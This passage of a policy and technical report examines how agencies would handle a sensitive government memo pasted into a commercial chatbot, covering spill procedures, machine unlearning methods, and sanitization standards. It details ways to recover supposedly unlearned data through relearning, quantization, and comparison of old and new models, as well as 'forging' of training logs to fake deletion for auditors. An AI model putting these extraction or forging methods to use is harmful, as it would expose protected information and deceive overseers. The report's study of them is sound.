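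The procedure breaks down at the containment step. The officer can delete the chat, switch off training for future chats and withdraw any shared link. But the agency can only ask the vendor to suspend its backups, lock the stored copy and stop its staff from opening it. A ten-day inquiry will also often end before OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion period does.

The formal inquiry can still go ahead, but the agency can't fully answer two of the questions from CNSS. One is "Where is the information now stored?" The agency can check the officer's computer and the visible chat history, but the memo and the chatbot's summary may also be in the vendor's logs and backups, in a saved "memory", in a queue for human reviewers, in a copy kept for a lawsuit or in a training dataset. CNSS also wants the team to trace the information to specific web, mail or file servers, but the agency's network logs won't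 show which of OpenAI's machines received the text.

The other question is "What individuals had access to the information?" Under the DoD manual, an inquiry must determine whether unauthorized people had access or could have had it. Some of the vendor's staff could have opened the chat, so the agency can't rule out a compromise without the vendor's access records. If a later model is trained on the memo, anyone with an account could in theory extract part of it. Listing all of these users as having had access would be misleading, but the instruction has no category for a billion users who each have a small chance of access.

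Asking the vendor for help can widen the disclosure. Under the DoD manual, technical clean-up teams must have clearances for the level of the information that may have spilled, and staff are to discuss the incident over secure communications whenever possible. Few engineers at a consumer service are likely to meet those conditions. If the memo were Secret, the agency would have to choose between letting uncleared people handle it and leaving it where it is. This is less of a problem for CUI. Either way, the agency can reduce the exposure by not telling the vendor why the chat matters.

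If one of the vendor's reviewers did read the memo, the agency could ask to debrief that person. The manual makes this optional for people who work neither for the government nor for a government contractor. The decision depends mainly on whether a debriefing would make the person more able or willing to protect the information. For a reviewer who reads thousands of flagged chats and has probably forgotten this one, a debriefing might have the opposite effect.

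### The memo on a contracted service

The response can be quite different on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's own AI platform. It opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini, and the department (which now also calls itself the War Department) later added ChatGPT and Grok, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) approves the platform for CUI but not for personally identifiable information, health information or classified information.

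Pasting the memo into GenAI.mil might therefore not be a spill, depending on whose account number it contains. If the number belongs to a company, the memo is presumably ordinary CUI, which is allowed. If it belongs to a person who trades under their own name, the number is probably personal information, which is not allowed. A user could easily miss this distinction, since the DoD manual treats personally identifiable information as a type of CUI.

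Suppose the number is personal. The officer reports it to the security office, although the Marine Corps message lists help desks only for technical problems, feedback and general questions. The department runs the platform, so it can presumably contain the spill by blocking access to the conversation while it investigates. Someone has to do this deliberately, because the platform keeps chat histories. The government should also learn more from its formal inquiry, because the vendor it asks about storage is bound by a contract.

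For remediation, the department can delete the conversation and have the vendor remove its own copies. GenAI.mil lets users upload files and get answers based on them, so the clean-up should also cover the uploaded file and any search index built from it. It is less clear whether the department could postpone sanitization. CNSS wrote the rule on postponement for "agency-controlled space", and a vendor's data center may not qualify, even under a government contract.

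The department can finish the procedure if the vendor never trained on the memo, but if the vendor trained on it in breach of the contract, the procedure stalls at remediation. The GSA clause described earlier gives civilian agencies a right to notice and deletion, but there is no approved way to delete one memo from a model and keep the rest. CNSS also expects the agency to know the exact locations of the information by the final report, and no engineer can identify the particular weights that hold an account number.

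### Rules for CUI and for contractors

Agencies have no single government-wide sequence of steps for CUI spills like the one for classified information. The federal CUI regulation requires each agency's senior CUI official to set up a process for reporting and investigating misuse, so the steps and deadlines vary. The core steps they share are in IR-9, which calls for identifying the information, isolating the contaminated system, eradicating the information and looking for other systems it may have reached.

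Some rules apply whatever the vendor's terms are. In its 2026 information security training, DoD tells staff to process CUI only on equipment the government has furnished or approved. An officer who photographs the memo and uploads it from a personal phone also breaks that rule and leaves another copy on the phone. If the memo contains personal information, the privacy office handles it as a breach, with its own reports and deadlines. If classified information was also involved, the security manager may have a parallel case.

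Contractors report through a different chain. A company with a classified contract reports a loss or suspected compromise to the agency that oversees its security, usually the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). According to the Department of the Air Force, contractors who work on a government site follow the site's security rules, but their employer normally decides on discipline. The site's security manager sends the inquiry results to the company, with a copy to DCSA, and the government can still withdraw the person's access.

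DFARS 252.204-7012, a standard clause in defense contracts that covers CUI, has long required contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours and to preserve images of affected systems for at least 90 days. Preserving an image is sensible after a hack, but after a spill the image also contains the misplaced text, so the contractor should agree with the agency on where to keep it and when to destroy it.

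Contractors get little guidance specific to chatbots. Bonnie (2026) writes in *AI Governance for CMMC Level 2*, an article for a compliance software company, that none of the defense acquisition clauses, cybersecurity certification practices or NIST requirements that apply to these contractors mentions generative AI by name. In September 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives reminded agencies to give contractors clear guidance on all aspects of handling CUI (ISOO, 2026). That guidance would be a natural place to explain what a contractor should do after pasting CUI into a chatbot.

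NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises on security rules for industry, heard in March that work on cleaning up spills on solid-state drives had stalled since the government shutdown. If an agency can't get agreement on how to clean up a drive in its possession, it will probably find it harder to agree with a vendor on how to clean up a model.

### Why fast cleanup does not undo a disclosure

In its supplement to the DoD manual, the Department of the Air Force counts every spill of classified data as an unauthorized disclosure, however quickly staff deal with it. A chat containing classified data would therefore count even if it were deleted within minutes. In an invented example on the tracking form, a civilian employee's résumé put Top Secret information on a website. The response included removing the résumé and deactivating the employee's profile, but the form still records an actual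 or potential loss or compromise.

The main text of the manual is slightly more lenient. It says that a spill may have involved no unauthorized disclosure, but that staff are to treat it as a possible compromise until the inquiry settles the question. Elsewhere, it says that classified information has been subjected to compromise if someone sent it over communications circuits not approved for it. A Secret paragraph pasted into a public chatbot would almost certainly have traveled that way. On either reading, deletion limits further exposure but doesn't change how the agency has to categorize the incident.

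This rule is reasonable for AI services because the vendor may copy the text to a backup or a review queue before the officer deletes the chat, and the agency can't see whether it did. A strict rule also removes the incentive to delete a chat quietly without reporting it, though it may frighten some employees into doing so.

When the inquiry confirms a compromise, the official with authority to classify the information reviews its classification and must report back within 72 hours. The official may keep the level, change it, or declassify the information because protecting it any longer is unrealistic. The official also considers countermeasures, which can start before the review is finished, such as changing a plan, redesigning a system or protecting related information more tightly. For the memo, the equivalent would be for the office that owns it to decide quickly whether the account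 number still needs protection.

The damage assessment takes longer. Specialists examine the practical effects on operations, programs and intelligence, and estimate the cost of countermeasures and, in the worst case, of replacing a weapons system that is no longer secure. The Defense Department aims to finish the assessment within six months of declaring the compromise. It requires one in cases involving espionage, intelligence information or leaks to the media, and encourages one in other cases.

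An assessment is still useful when nobody can recover the material, because its purpose is to work out what an adversary could do with the information and what the government should change. If the material is unrecoverable and outside US jurisdiction, the incident report and the location of the compromise are classified at the same level as the material. A report that a Secret document had ended up with a Chinese AI company would therefore probably be Secret. Publishing the company's name could show others where to look for the document.

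This timetable doesn't suit AI training. A damage assessment normally looks back at an event that is over, but a vendor such as Anthropic may keep an eligible chat for up to five years. An assessment could close after six months, having correctly found that no model had trained on the memo, and a model released the following year could still have trained on it. An agency that can't confirm that the vendor deleted the memo should set a date to check again.

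### What the AI-specific guidance covers

Recent government guidance on AI is mostly about preventing spills. ISOO (2026) issued a notice on 30 March 2026 that prohibits agency staff from entering classified information or CUI into an AI system that is "Internet-enabled", connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control or otherwise connected to an environment not approved for the material. Read literally, "Internet-enabled" might also rule out GenAI.mil, which can draw on the web, so ISOO presumably means unapproved connections. The notice doesn't include steps for someone who has already broken the rule. It is the only notice on ISOO's list, which runs to November 2026, whose title mentions AI, and no title on the list refers to cleaning up spills.

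ISOO's categories for AI systems could also mislead a security office. An "open" system adapts to new inputs, and ISOO's examples include chatbots that learn from what users type. A "closed" system stays the same until its developers change it. A commercial chatbot fits neither category well, because its weights stay fixed between releases but the vendor may train the next model on users' chats. ISOO's third category is more useful. An "asymmetric" system can take in outside information but doesn't use or pass on what the user enters beyond the session or a boundary an administrator sets. An agency that wants to keep spills out of a model's weights should ask a vendor for that restriction.

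CISA, DCSA, NIST and FedRAMP (the program that approves cloud services for federal use) do not appear to have published separate clean-up steps for text submitted to a commercial model. The Australian guidance described earlier deals mainly with what staff may enter rather than how to clean up a spill.

The closest thing to AI-specific spill guidance is DoD (2025), a guide to managing cybersecurity risks in AI systems that the department operates or has others operate for it. The guide recommends separate security controls for AI models and for the infrastructure that hosts them, meaning computers, storage and networks. For systems in use, it recommends IR-9, the control for responding to spills, for the infrastructure but not for the models. Yet its section on retiring AI systems lists model weights among the things staff have to account for so that sensitive material doesn't leave the department's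 control. Organizations can adapt the recommendations, so a security team could include the model in its spill plan. But a team that followed them as written would clean the infrastructure after a spill and might not consider the weights until it retired the system.

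## Does machine unlearning remove the information?

Retraining a model from scratch without the contracting officer's four-page memo removes whatever the model learned from it, but no vendor is likely to pay for that. The cheaper methods edit the finished model. In most tests they hide information instead of removing it, and a little further training brings it back. Text from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than text from pretraining, though the evidence is thin.

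Even after complete removal, someone with access to both the old and the new model can compare them and recover some of the deleted text.

### Retraining without the data

Training involves chance. The software starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same dataset produce different models. *Exact unlearning* therefore can't mean producing one particular set of weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define it by the whole range of possible results. If $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the dataset, $x$ the memo and $U$ the unlearning procedure, unlearning is exact when

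$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, x) \in S] = \Pr[A(D \setminus x) \in S]$$

for every set $S$ of possible models. In other words, the chance of ending up with any given model has to be the same as if the vendor had never had the memo.

A vendor can't fully remove the memo's influence by subtracting its contribution from the weights. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so every update after the model trains on the memo depends on it slightly. The vendor has to retrain, either from weights saved before the model trained on the memo or from random ones, and leave out every version of the memo, including the chatbot's summary and any colleague's upload.

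Bourtoule and colleagues propose a form of retraining that takes less compute, called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". The vendor splits the data into shards and trains one model on each. It also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the weights before adding each slice. The system answers a question by taking a vote across the models' outputs. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the vendor goes back to the weights saved before the slice that contains it, and retrains only that model from that point without the record.

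Suppose a vendor spends $100 million on training and uses 20 shards with 50 slices each. Retraining one shard costs $5 million. If each stage makes the same number of passes over all the slices added so far, restarting from a random slice costs about two-thirds of that on average, or $3.4 million. This is much less than the $100 million cost of retraining everything, but far more than the memo's expected loss, estimated earlier at about $360.

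The saving also shrinks as requests accumulate. If the vendor collects $k$ requests for records in random shards before it retrains, it has to retrain about $20(1 - 0.95^k)$ shards. Eight requests affect 6.7 of the 20 shards on average, and 60 affect 19. A company with hundreds of millions of users would surely get more than 60, so it would have to retrain nearly everything. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saves time only with fewer than about three requests per shard.

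In tests on small datasets, SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices handled 8 deletion requests on shopping data 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but the vendor then can't use SISA to delete anything from that earlier training.

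The ImageNet result suggests why vendors seldom, if ever, build large language models this way. Each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and the vendor would have to run all 20 for every answer. It would also have to store 1,000 sets of weights, which would take up two million gigabytes if each model has a trillion weights at two bytes each. The vendor would have to choose this design before training, long before anyone knew about the memo.

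### Certified unlearning

A less strict definition asks only that the edited model be hard to distinguish from a retrained one. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call a removal procedure $M$ certified at level ε if, for every dataset, every record $x$ in it and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[M(A(D), D, x) \in S]}{\Pr[A(D \setminus x) \in S]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

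The removal is exact when ε is zero. The limit resembles the one in differential privacy but covers only data that someone has asked to remove, so the model can still learn from everything else.

Guo and colleagues achieve this for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. With the loss functions they use, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and training finds the weights $w^*$ at that point. Deleting a record moves the lowest point slightly. A single calculation estimates where it goes:

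$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how strongly the deleted record was pulling on the weights, and $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves around them. The estimate is usually slightly off, and the error could reveal something about the record. The vendor hides this error by adding a random term to the loss during the original training, so this method also requires the vendor to prepare for deletions in advance.

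Large neural networks break these assumptions. Their loss has many low points, so the calculation has no single correct answer to approach. For a model with a trillion weights, the matrix $H$ would have 10²⁴ entries, and inverting it would take about 10³⁶ operations. Later theory still relies on similar assumptions. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) says the main remaining challenge is checking whether they hold for transformers, the type of network behind chatbots.

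Some newer certificates cover neural networks. Their guarantee comes from random noise added during further training on the remaining data, and this noise tends to lower the model's quality. Nobody appears to have applied these certificates to a leading commercial model.

Guo and colleagues also warn that a model can be very close to a retrained one and still reveal the deleted record. They describe a linear model in which one weight is exactly zero unless a particular record was in the training data. If an approximate method leaves that weight tiny but nonzero, anyone who looks at it can tell the record was there.

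### How approximate methods edit a model

The approximate methods lack that guarantee, but a vendor can run them on an existing model in hours or days. The simplest is *gradient ascent*, which changes the weights slightly at each step to raise the loss on the memo instead of lowering it.

There is no upper limit to the loss, so this can go on until the model is useless. Vendors would normally combine it with ordinary training on text the model should keep, a method called *gradient difference*:

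$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

The number α sets how much weight the retained text gets. If α is too low, the model loses other abilities, and if it is too high, the memo stays in the model.

According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), gradient ascent puts a model on a new path that changes its outputs without reliably eliminating the information behind them. It doesn't retrace the path that training took, although it sounds like training in reverse. Stronger gradient ascent does more damage because the same weights also serve unrelated abilities.

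*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) is a gentler version. It compares the model's current probability for the text, $p(x)$, with the probability before unlearning, $p_0(x)$, and minimizes

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal, and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. The push weakens as the text becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, it falls to about 18 percent of its original strength once the text is ten billion times less likely than at the start. Spread over the memo's 2,500 tokens, that is a drop in probability of only about 1 percent per token, so a vendor would have to split the memo into short pieces or adjust for its length.

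Other methods change the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a few layers of the network to produce scrambled activations when the prompt concerns the unwanted material, typically by pushing the activations in a random direction. A second term in the loss keeps activations on other text close to their original values. Later layers then receive little usable information about the unwanted material, although the weights in the rest of the network may still encode it.

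Applying gradient ascent too strongly to a secret like the account number can also expose it. If the true digits become far less likely than random ones, the number will rank last among the billion candidates instead of first, and an attacker who can rank them all would find it just as easily.

### What TOFU and MUSE measure

Researchers compare these methods on standard tests such as TOFU, a set of questions and answers about authors that GPT-4 made up. No model has been trained on these authors beforehand. The tester fine-tunes a model on all of them, then applies an unlearning method to some, which make up 1 percent of the data in the smallest version of the test. The model should stop answering questions about those authors and keep answering the rest. Another copy, fine-tuned without those authors, shows what exact unlearning would achieve.

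MUSE uses longer texts. Its news collection contains BBC articles from after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to keep. Its six criteria are whether the model still copies the deleted articles, whether it can still answer questions about them, whether a membership test reveals the deletion, how well the model performs on the retained text, and how well the method works for larger deletions and for repeated ones.

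TOFU's test material resembles the memo's individual facts, and MUSE's resembles its paragraph. But in both benchmarks, the model learns the material in a short round of fine-tuning just before unlearning it, whereas a vendor might have used the memo in pretraining and then trained the model on other data for months.

A good score is also weak evidence that the information has left the weights, since most of the criteria measure what the model outputs. *BLADE* (August 2026) reported a combined score for forgetting and retained ability of 0.97 out of 1 on the smallest TOFU deletion, compared with 0.83 for the next-best method. But the method's performance fell when its developers fine-tuned the model again on the deleted material.

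That kind of test can mislead, because a model trained on the text it was supposed to forget may simply learn it again, as a model that had never seen the text would. A better test would check whether the model recovers information that the tester did not supply.

### Is the information gone or only hidden?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed such a test. They begin with a definition that fits the memo well. Suppose the true account number had been a different one. If unlearning had removed it, the final weights would not differ in any predictable way. Formally, the weights after unlearning, $U(\theta)$, and the secret $Y$ share no information:

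$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

To test whether unlearning removes information, researchers use facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years in which unconnected events happened. They have the model unlearn all of the facts, then fine-tune it on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help with another, so if the model now gets the remaining facts right, it must have kept them despite the unlearning.

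Most of the experiments used the open model Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each adjusted so that the model lost at most 5 percent of its accuracy on other material. For facts learned in pretraining, fine-tuning restored accuracy to at least 88 percent of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on other questions fell to 25 percent, fine-tuning recovered most of the forgotten facts.

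An attacker could use the same approach on official documents. If a vendor made a model unlearn 100 memos from one office, an attacker who had 80 of them and could fine-tune the model might recover parts of the other 20.

The results were different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, which are fairly similar to random account numbers, and fine-tuned the model on them before the unlearning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate stayed below 35 percent. A model that had never seen the birth years could reach 31 percent accuracy on the questions, so little or no information seems to have survived. After RMU, however, most of the birth years could be recovered.

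As a check, the researchers built a model in which the birthdays were certain to remain. They put the birthdays into the first half of the network's layers and let the unlearning change only the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35 percent, but fine-tuning the model on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83 percent. The test can therefore find hidden birthdays, which makes the low recovery rates more believable.

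This is the best evidence that a vendor might be able to remove a memo it had used only in fine-tuning. But it comes from one dataset and one kind of attack, and Deeb and Roger warn that failing to recover information doesn't guarantee that it was removed. If a model stored each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others.

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and another method, LLMU, on questions about hazardous knowledge. Even training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. In some cases, rewording a question or putting five solved examples in front of it could raise accuracy more than tenfold without changing the weights.

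According to *KUDA* (2026), other researchers have recovered deleted information by fine-tuning a model only on text it was meant to keep, or by *quantization*, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, and rounding can undo that. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.43 to 0.44 and the compressed model stores only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.4. Modest changes to a language model's weights have also restored what it had seemed to forget, a similar weakness that *SoK* (2026) describes as "shallow" forgetting.

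Accidental recovery may be the bigger worry for an agency. Vendors routinely fine-tune their models and compress them to reduce running costs, and either step could bring the memo back without anyone intending it. A test done right after the unlearning would miss this, so the vendor would have to test the compressed version that customers use, and test again after every update.

### Methods built to resist recovery

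More recent methods are harder to reverse, but no published test shows one matching a retrained model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that earlier methods failed because most of them separate the material to forget from the material to keep along the few directions in which the model's activations vary most. Fine-tuning easily reverses changes along those directions. The proposed method also makes changes along the minor directions, and those changes largely survive fine-tuning. After a relearning attack, a model treated with this method answered questions about cyberattacks much less accurately than one treated with earlier methods.

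*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar improvement on TOFU. The researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on the deleted authors. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered the information quickly, while those unlearned with the paper's method recovered it more slowly. A model that had never seen these authors learned it more slowly still.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026) applied one fixed relearning attack to unlearned versions of several open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. On three of them, the unlearning methods that looked best before the attack let it recover the most forgotten material. Some methods appeared to resist the attack only because they had ruined the model, and even that didn't reliably protect the material. After gradient ascent had ruined Zephyr 7B, the attack raised the model's general accuracy from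 26 to 55 percent and its accuracy on the forgotten material by 17 points. A vendor that picks a method by the usual pre-attack scores could therefore end up with one of the least durable.

In *distillation*, the vendor makes the model unlearn the memo by one of the ordinary methods, then trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate its outputs. Information that is still in the old weights but no longer affects the outputs can't reach the new model. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on the outputs carrying no trace of the memo. If the old model still gives the account number's digits a slightly raised probability, the new one could learn to do the same. Training a new model also costs far more than an edit, so a vendor would be unlikely to do it for one memo, though it might if it were already building a smaller model from a larger one.

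A vendor can also keep risky data in a part of the model that it can remove later. It could freeze the main weights, train a small set of added weights on each month's chats, and switch off the set from the month when the officer pasted the memo. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) counts a related technique as exact unlearning. That technique trains models on separate parts of the data, merges them, and leaves out the affected part after a deletion request.

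For chats used in fine-tuning, this design seems the most promising option, because removal doesn't depend on finding the memo's traces among billions of weights. But some of the memo's content could still reach the main weights if the vendor later trains them on answers from the combined model. The vendor would also have to spread users' chats over many small parts, or it would lose a whole month's improvements with each removal. Like SISA, the design helps only if the vendor adopted it before the spill.

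### Comparing the model before and after a deletion

Exact unlearning removes the text from the new model but leaves the old one unchanged. Wu and colleagues show that an attacker with access to both models can learn more than from the old one alone, because the differences between them indicate what the vendor deleted.

The attacker starts with the beginning of a deleted passage and gets both models' probabilities for each possible next token $t$. They then combine them:

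$$\log q(t) = \log p_{\text{new}}(t) + w\,[\log p_{\text{old}}(t) - \log p_{\text{new}}(t)]$$

With $w$ above 1, the formula boosts tokens that are more likely under the old model than under the new one. Suppose the next digit of the account number is 7, but the old model gives 4 a 20 percent chance and 7 only 15 percent, so its top choice is wrong. The new model, trained without the memo, also gives 4 a 20 percent chance but gives 7 only 10 percent. With $w = 2$, the combined score is 0.20 for 4 and 0.225 for 7, so the attacker picks the right digit. To avoid nonsense, the attacker considers only tokens that are reasonably likely under the old model.

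Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on several datasets, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the pretrained models without a tenth of the data. The attacker had part of each example and tried to produce the rest. That part was the first half of each sentence for news articles, the question for TOFU, and details such as a patient's name and date of birth for a set of invented medical records. The table shows how often the attacker got the rest exactly right.

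| Data and model | New model only | Old model only | Both compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE news, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Invented medical records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The column for the new model confirms that retraining works against an attacker who has only that model. Comparing the old and new models helped the attacker most when the old model had memorized the text moderately. After many passes of training, the attacker could extract so much from the old model alone that the new one added little.

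Two defenses performed poorly. Adding unrelated data to the retraining, up to ten times the amount deleted, lowered the attacker's success only slightly and more than doubled the cost. Adding noise to each training step stopped most of the extra leakage, but the noise required left the model barely better than it had been before any fine-tuning.

The memo is harder to extract than these texts. The attacker needs part of the passage and both models' token probabilities, and the experiments used two or three passes over small datasets. Two releases of a commercial model also differ by far more than one deletion. The risk is greatest when a vendor publishes its weights, since anyone may have kept the old version. It could also be serious if a vendor replaced a model only to delete one agency's documents, because the two versions would then differ only because of those documents and the randomness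 of training.

An attacker who expects a deletion can query the old model about the memo, save the probabilities, and compare them with the new model's even after the vendor has withdrawn the old one.

### Can a vendor prove that it has unlearned something?

An agency that asks a vendor to remove the memo will want evidence that the vendor did so. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the finished weights can't provide it, because different datasets can produce the same weights. On this argument, a model that trained on the memo may look exactly like one that never did.

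They demonstrate this with a technique they call *forging*. Training software averages the effect of a whole batch of texts before it changes the weights. If the batch is large, another batch without the memo can produce nearly the same average. A dishonest vendor can go through its training log, find every step whose batch $B$ included the memo, and look for a substitute batch $B'$ such that

$$\lVert w_{i+1} - g(w_i, B') \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

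Here $w_i$ and $w_{i+1}$ are the logged weights before and after the step, $g$ is the training rule, and ε is the error an auditor will tolerate. The vendor then swaps the batches in the log, leaves the weights unchanged, and claims it trained without the memo.

Thudi and colleagues used a simple search, drawing many random batches from the remaining data and keeping the one that came closest. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000 images, the error was about one in a million. They also proved that forging gets easier as batches grow. They conclude that a vendor can't prove unlearning with its weights or an ordinary training log, and that an auditor has to check the process that produced them.

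Although a model's weights can't prove that a deletion succeeded, they can show that it failed. If a model gives the memo's random account number a probability of one in ten, that is excellent evidence that the vendor has not removed it, regardless of what the log records.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reply that an alert auditor would catch most existing forgeries. An auditor allows for some error because the same calculation can come out slightly differently each time a graphics chip runs it. Suliman and colleagues measured this noise for four small networks and found that forging left much larger errors. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the noise at the usual levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times the noise in the less precise bfloat16 format.

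But a vendor hiding one memo would need to replace only one text per batch. The errors then varied much more, from about ten times the noise to nearly 100,000 times. In bfloat16, which developers commonly use to train large models, some forgeries had errors no larger than the noise. The reply is therefore weakest under the conditions closest to the memo's. The largest network tested also had under six million weights.

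An auditor also has to know how much noise to expect. For one small network, rerunning the training on the same type of chip gave an error of about one in 100 million, while an honest vendor's log from a different chip could be off by one in a million. The auditor has to set a limit high enough to avoid accusing honest vendors but low enough to catch forgeries. Suliman and colleagues found that the noise disappears when the auditor uses the same hardware and software with certain speed optimizations switched off, so an agency could ask the vendor to retrain under those conditions.

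*The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, the chance of finding a suitable substitute at random is vanishingly small, so a forgery has to be deliberate. An auditor can make deliberate forgery harder by getting a cryptographic fingerprint of every batch from the vendor before retraining begins. If the vendor swaps a batch afterward, the new batch won't match the fingerprint.

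*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) reviews ways to build such checks into the process. Retraining can run inside a protected area of a processor that records which data went in, as researchers have proposed for SISA. Or the vendor can produce a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed steps, much like the proofs proposed for fine-tuning. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes one such proof system, with specific defenses against forging.

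Generating these proofs for full retraining was still impractical in December 2025, according to *ZK-APEX* (2025). Until that changes, an agency would need an auditor inside the company who can see the list of training data, watch the retraining and compare the result with the model that customers use. Even a flawless proof that the vendor left out one file wouldn't rule out a paraphrase of its contents in another file.

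## Would unlearning meet a sanitization requirement?

Approximate unlearning would not meet the US government's main sanitization standard today, because nobody can say how much effort an attacker would need to recover the contracting officer's memo. Retraining the model without the memo could meet the standard, provided the vendor also destroyed every copy of the old weights. The standard may not apply to trained models at all, since it was written for drives, phones and cloud storage.

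### What NIST requires

The standard is NIST Special Publication 800-88, whose second revision came out in September 2025. NIST's notice of the release, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the target data "infeasible for a given level of effort". The federal CUI rule names the publication as a source of destruction methods, so it is the obvious standard to use for the memo. The publication doesn't bind national security systems unless the officials in charge of them adopt it.

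Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, set out three methods in the public draft of July 2025:

| Method | What staff do | Attacker it has to defeat | Can anyone reuse the media? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrite or reset every storage location a user can reach | Someone with simple tools and the ordinary user interface | Yes |
| Purge | Use special device commands, or erase an encryption key | A state-of-the-art laboratory | Usually |
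| Destroy | Burn, melt, shred or pulverize the media | A state-of-the-art laboratory | No |

The "given level of effort" is therefore less flexible than it sounds, because an agency that chooses purge has to assume its opponent has the kind of laboratory a foreign state might have.

In the final version, NIST now advises purge, a stricter method, over clear "when possible", according to Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for a company that sells erasure software. The article adds that clear suits less sensitive data on media that stay inside the organization. Under the CUI rule, the memo is at least moderately sensitive, and a consumer vendor's servers are outside the agency's control, so purge seems to be the right level for the memo.

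One purge technique, *cryptographic erase*, matters a lot for the comparison with unlearning. The device encrypts everything it stores, and staff later destroy the key instead of the data. The encrypted data stay on the drive, but an attacker has to break the encryption or guess the key. Guessing a 128-bit key takes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ tries on average, or more than five trillion years at a billion billion tries a second. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on the technique if sensitive data reached the device before encryption was switched on, or if someone may have kept a copy of the key. They also write that cryptographic erase may be the only workable option for cloud storage, where customers can't reach the physical drives.

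Staff then check the result in two steps. In *verification*, they establish whether the technique ran to completion, usually from the tool's own report. In *validation*, they decide whether the target data is out of reach and whether the organization accepts any remaining risk. Under the draft, staff don't have to read back samples of a wiped drive unless their organization requires it. For each item, they fill in a certificate with the manufacturer, model and serial number; the method, technique and tool; how they verified the result; and the names and signatures of those responsible.

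### Stricter rules for classified media

For classified material, Defense Department rules refer to NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), which binds NSA's own staff and contractors. NSA defines sanitization as removing information so that nobody can recover it "using any known technique or analysis", and expects the process to leave the device inoperable. For a solid-state drive, that means grinding it up in an approved machine or burning it at more than 500°C. The device's owner then decides separately whether the remains count as unclassified.

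NSA makes an exception for ordinary working memory, which counts as sanitized within an hour of losing power. That exception would cover the copy of a model in the memory of the vendor's chips, but not the files the vendor loads the model from.

Overwriting a drive is not enough for disposal. STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), a copy of a Defense Department (DoD) checklist, states that overwriting can't declassify a drive and that clearing a drive allows its reuse only in the same classified environment. This is stricter than the DoD manual's rule on reusing drives after a Secret spill.

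An edited model couldn't satisfy NSA's definition while it stayed in service on the same drives, no matter how well it was edited. If a Secret paragraph had entered the weights, the vendor would have to retrain without it, put the new model on clean drives and destroy the old drives.

### Does the standard cover a trained model?

The definitions in NIST's draft are broad enough to include weights. Information storage media range from hard drives to "virtual" storage such as cloud services, and the draft defines *storage* as "the retrievable retention of data". Chandramouli and Hibbard say the concern is the recorded data, not the media itself. If someone can retrieve the memo's account number from a model, it seems fair to call the number stored data and the drive that holds the weights its medium.

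The procedures fit much less well. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organization can identify where its information is. Staff can identify the disk that holds the memo even if they can't find the exact block, and they can identify a model's weights file but not the numbers inside it that encode the memo. Under the draft, staff who can't remove data "surgically" may expand the operation to all user data on the device. For a model, this would mean erasing the entire weights file.

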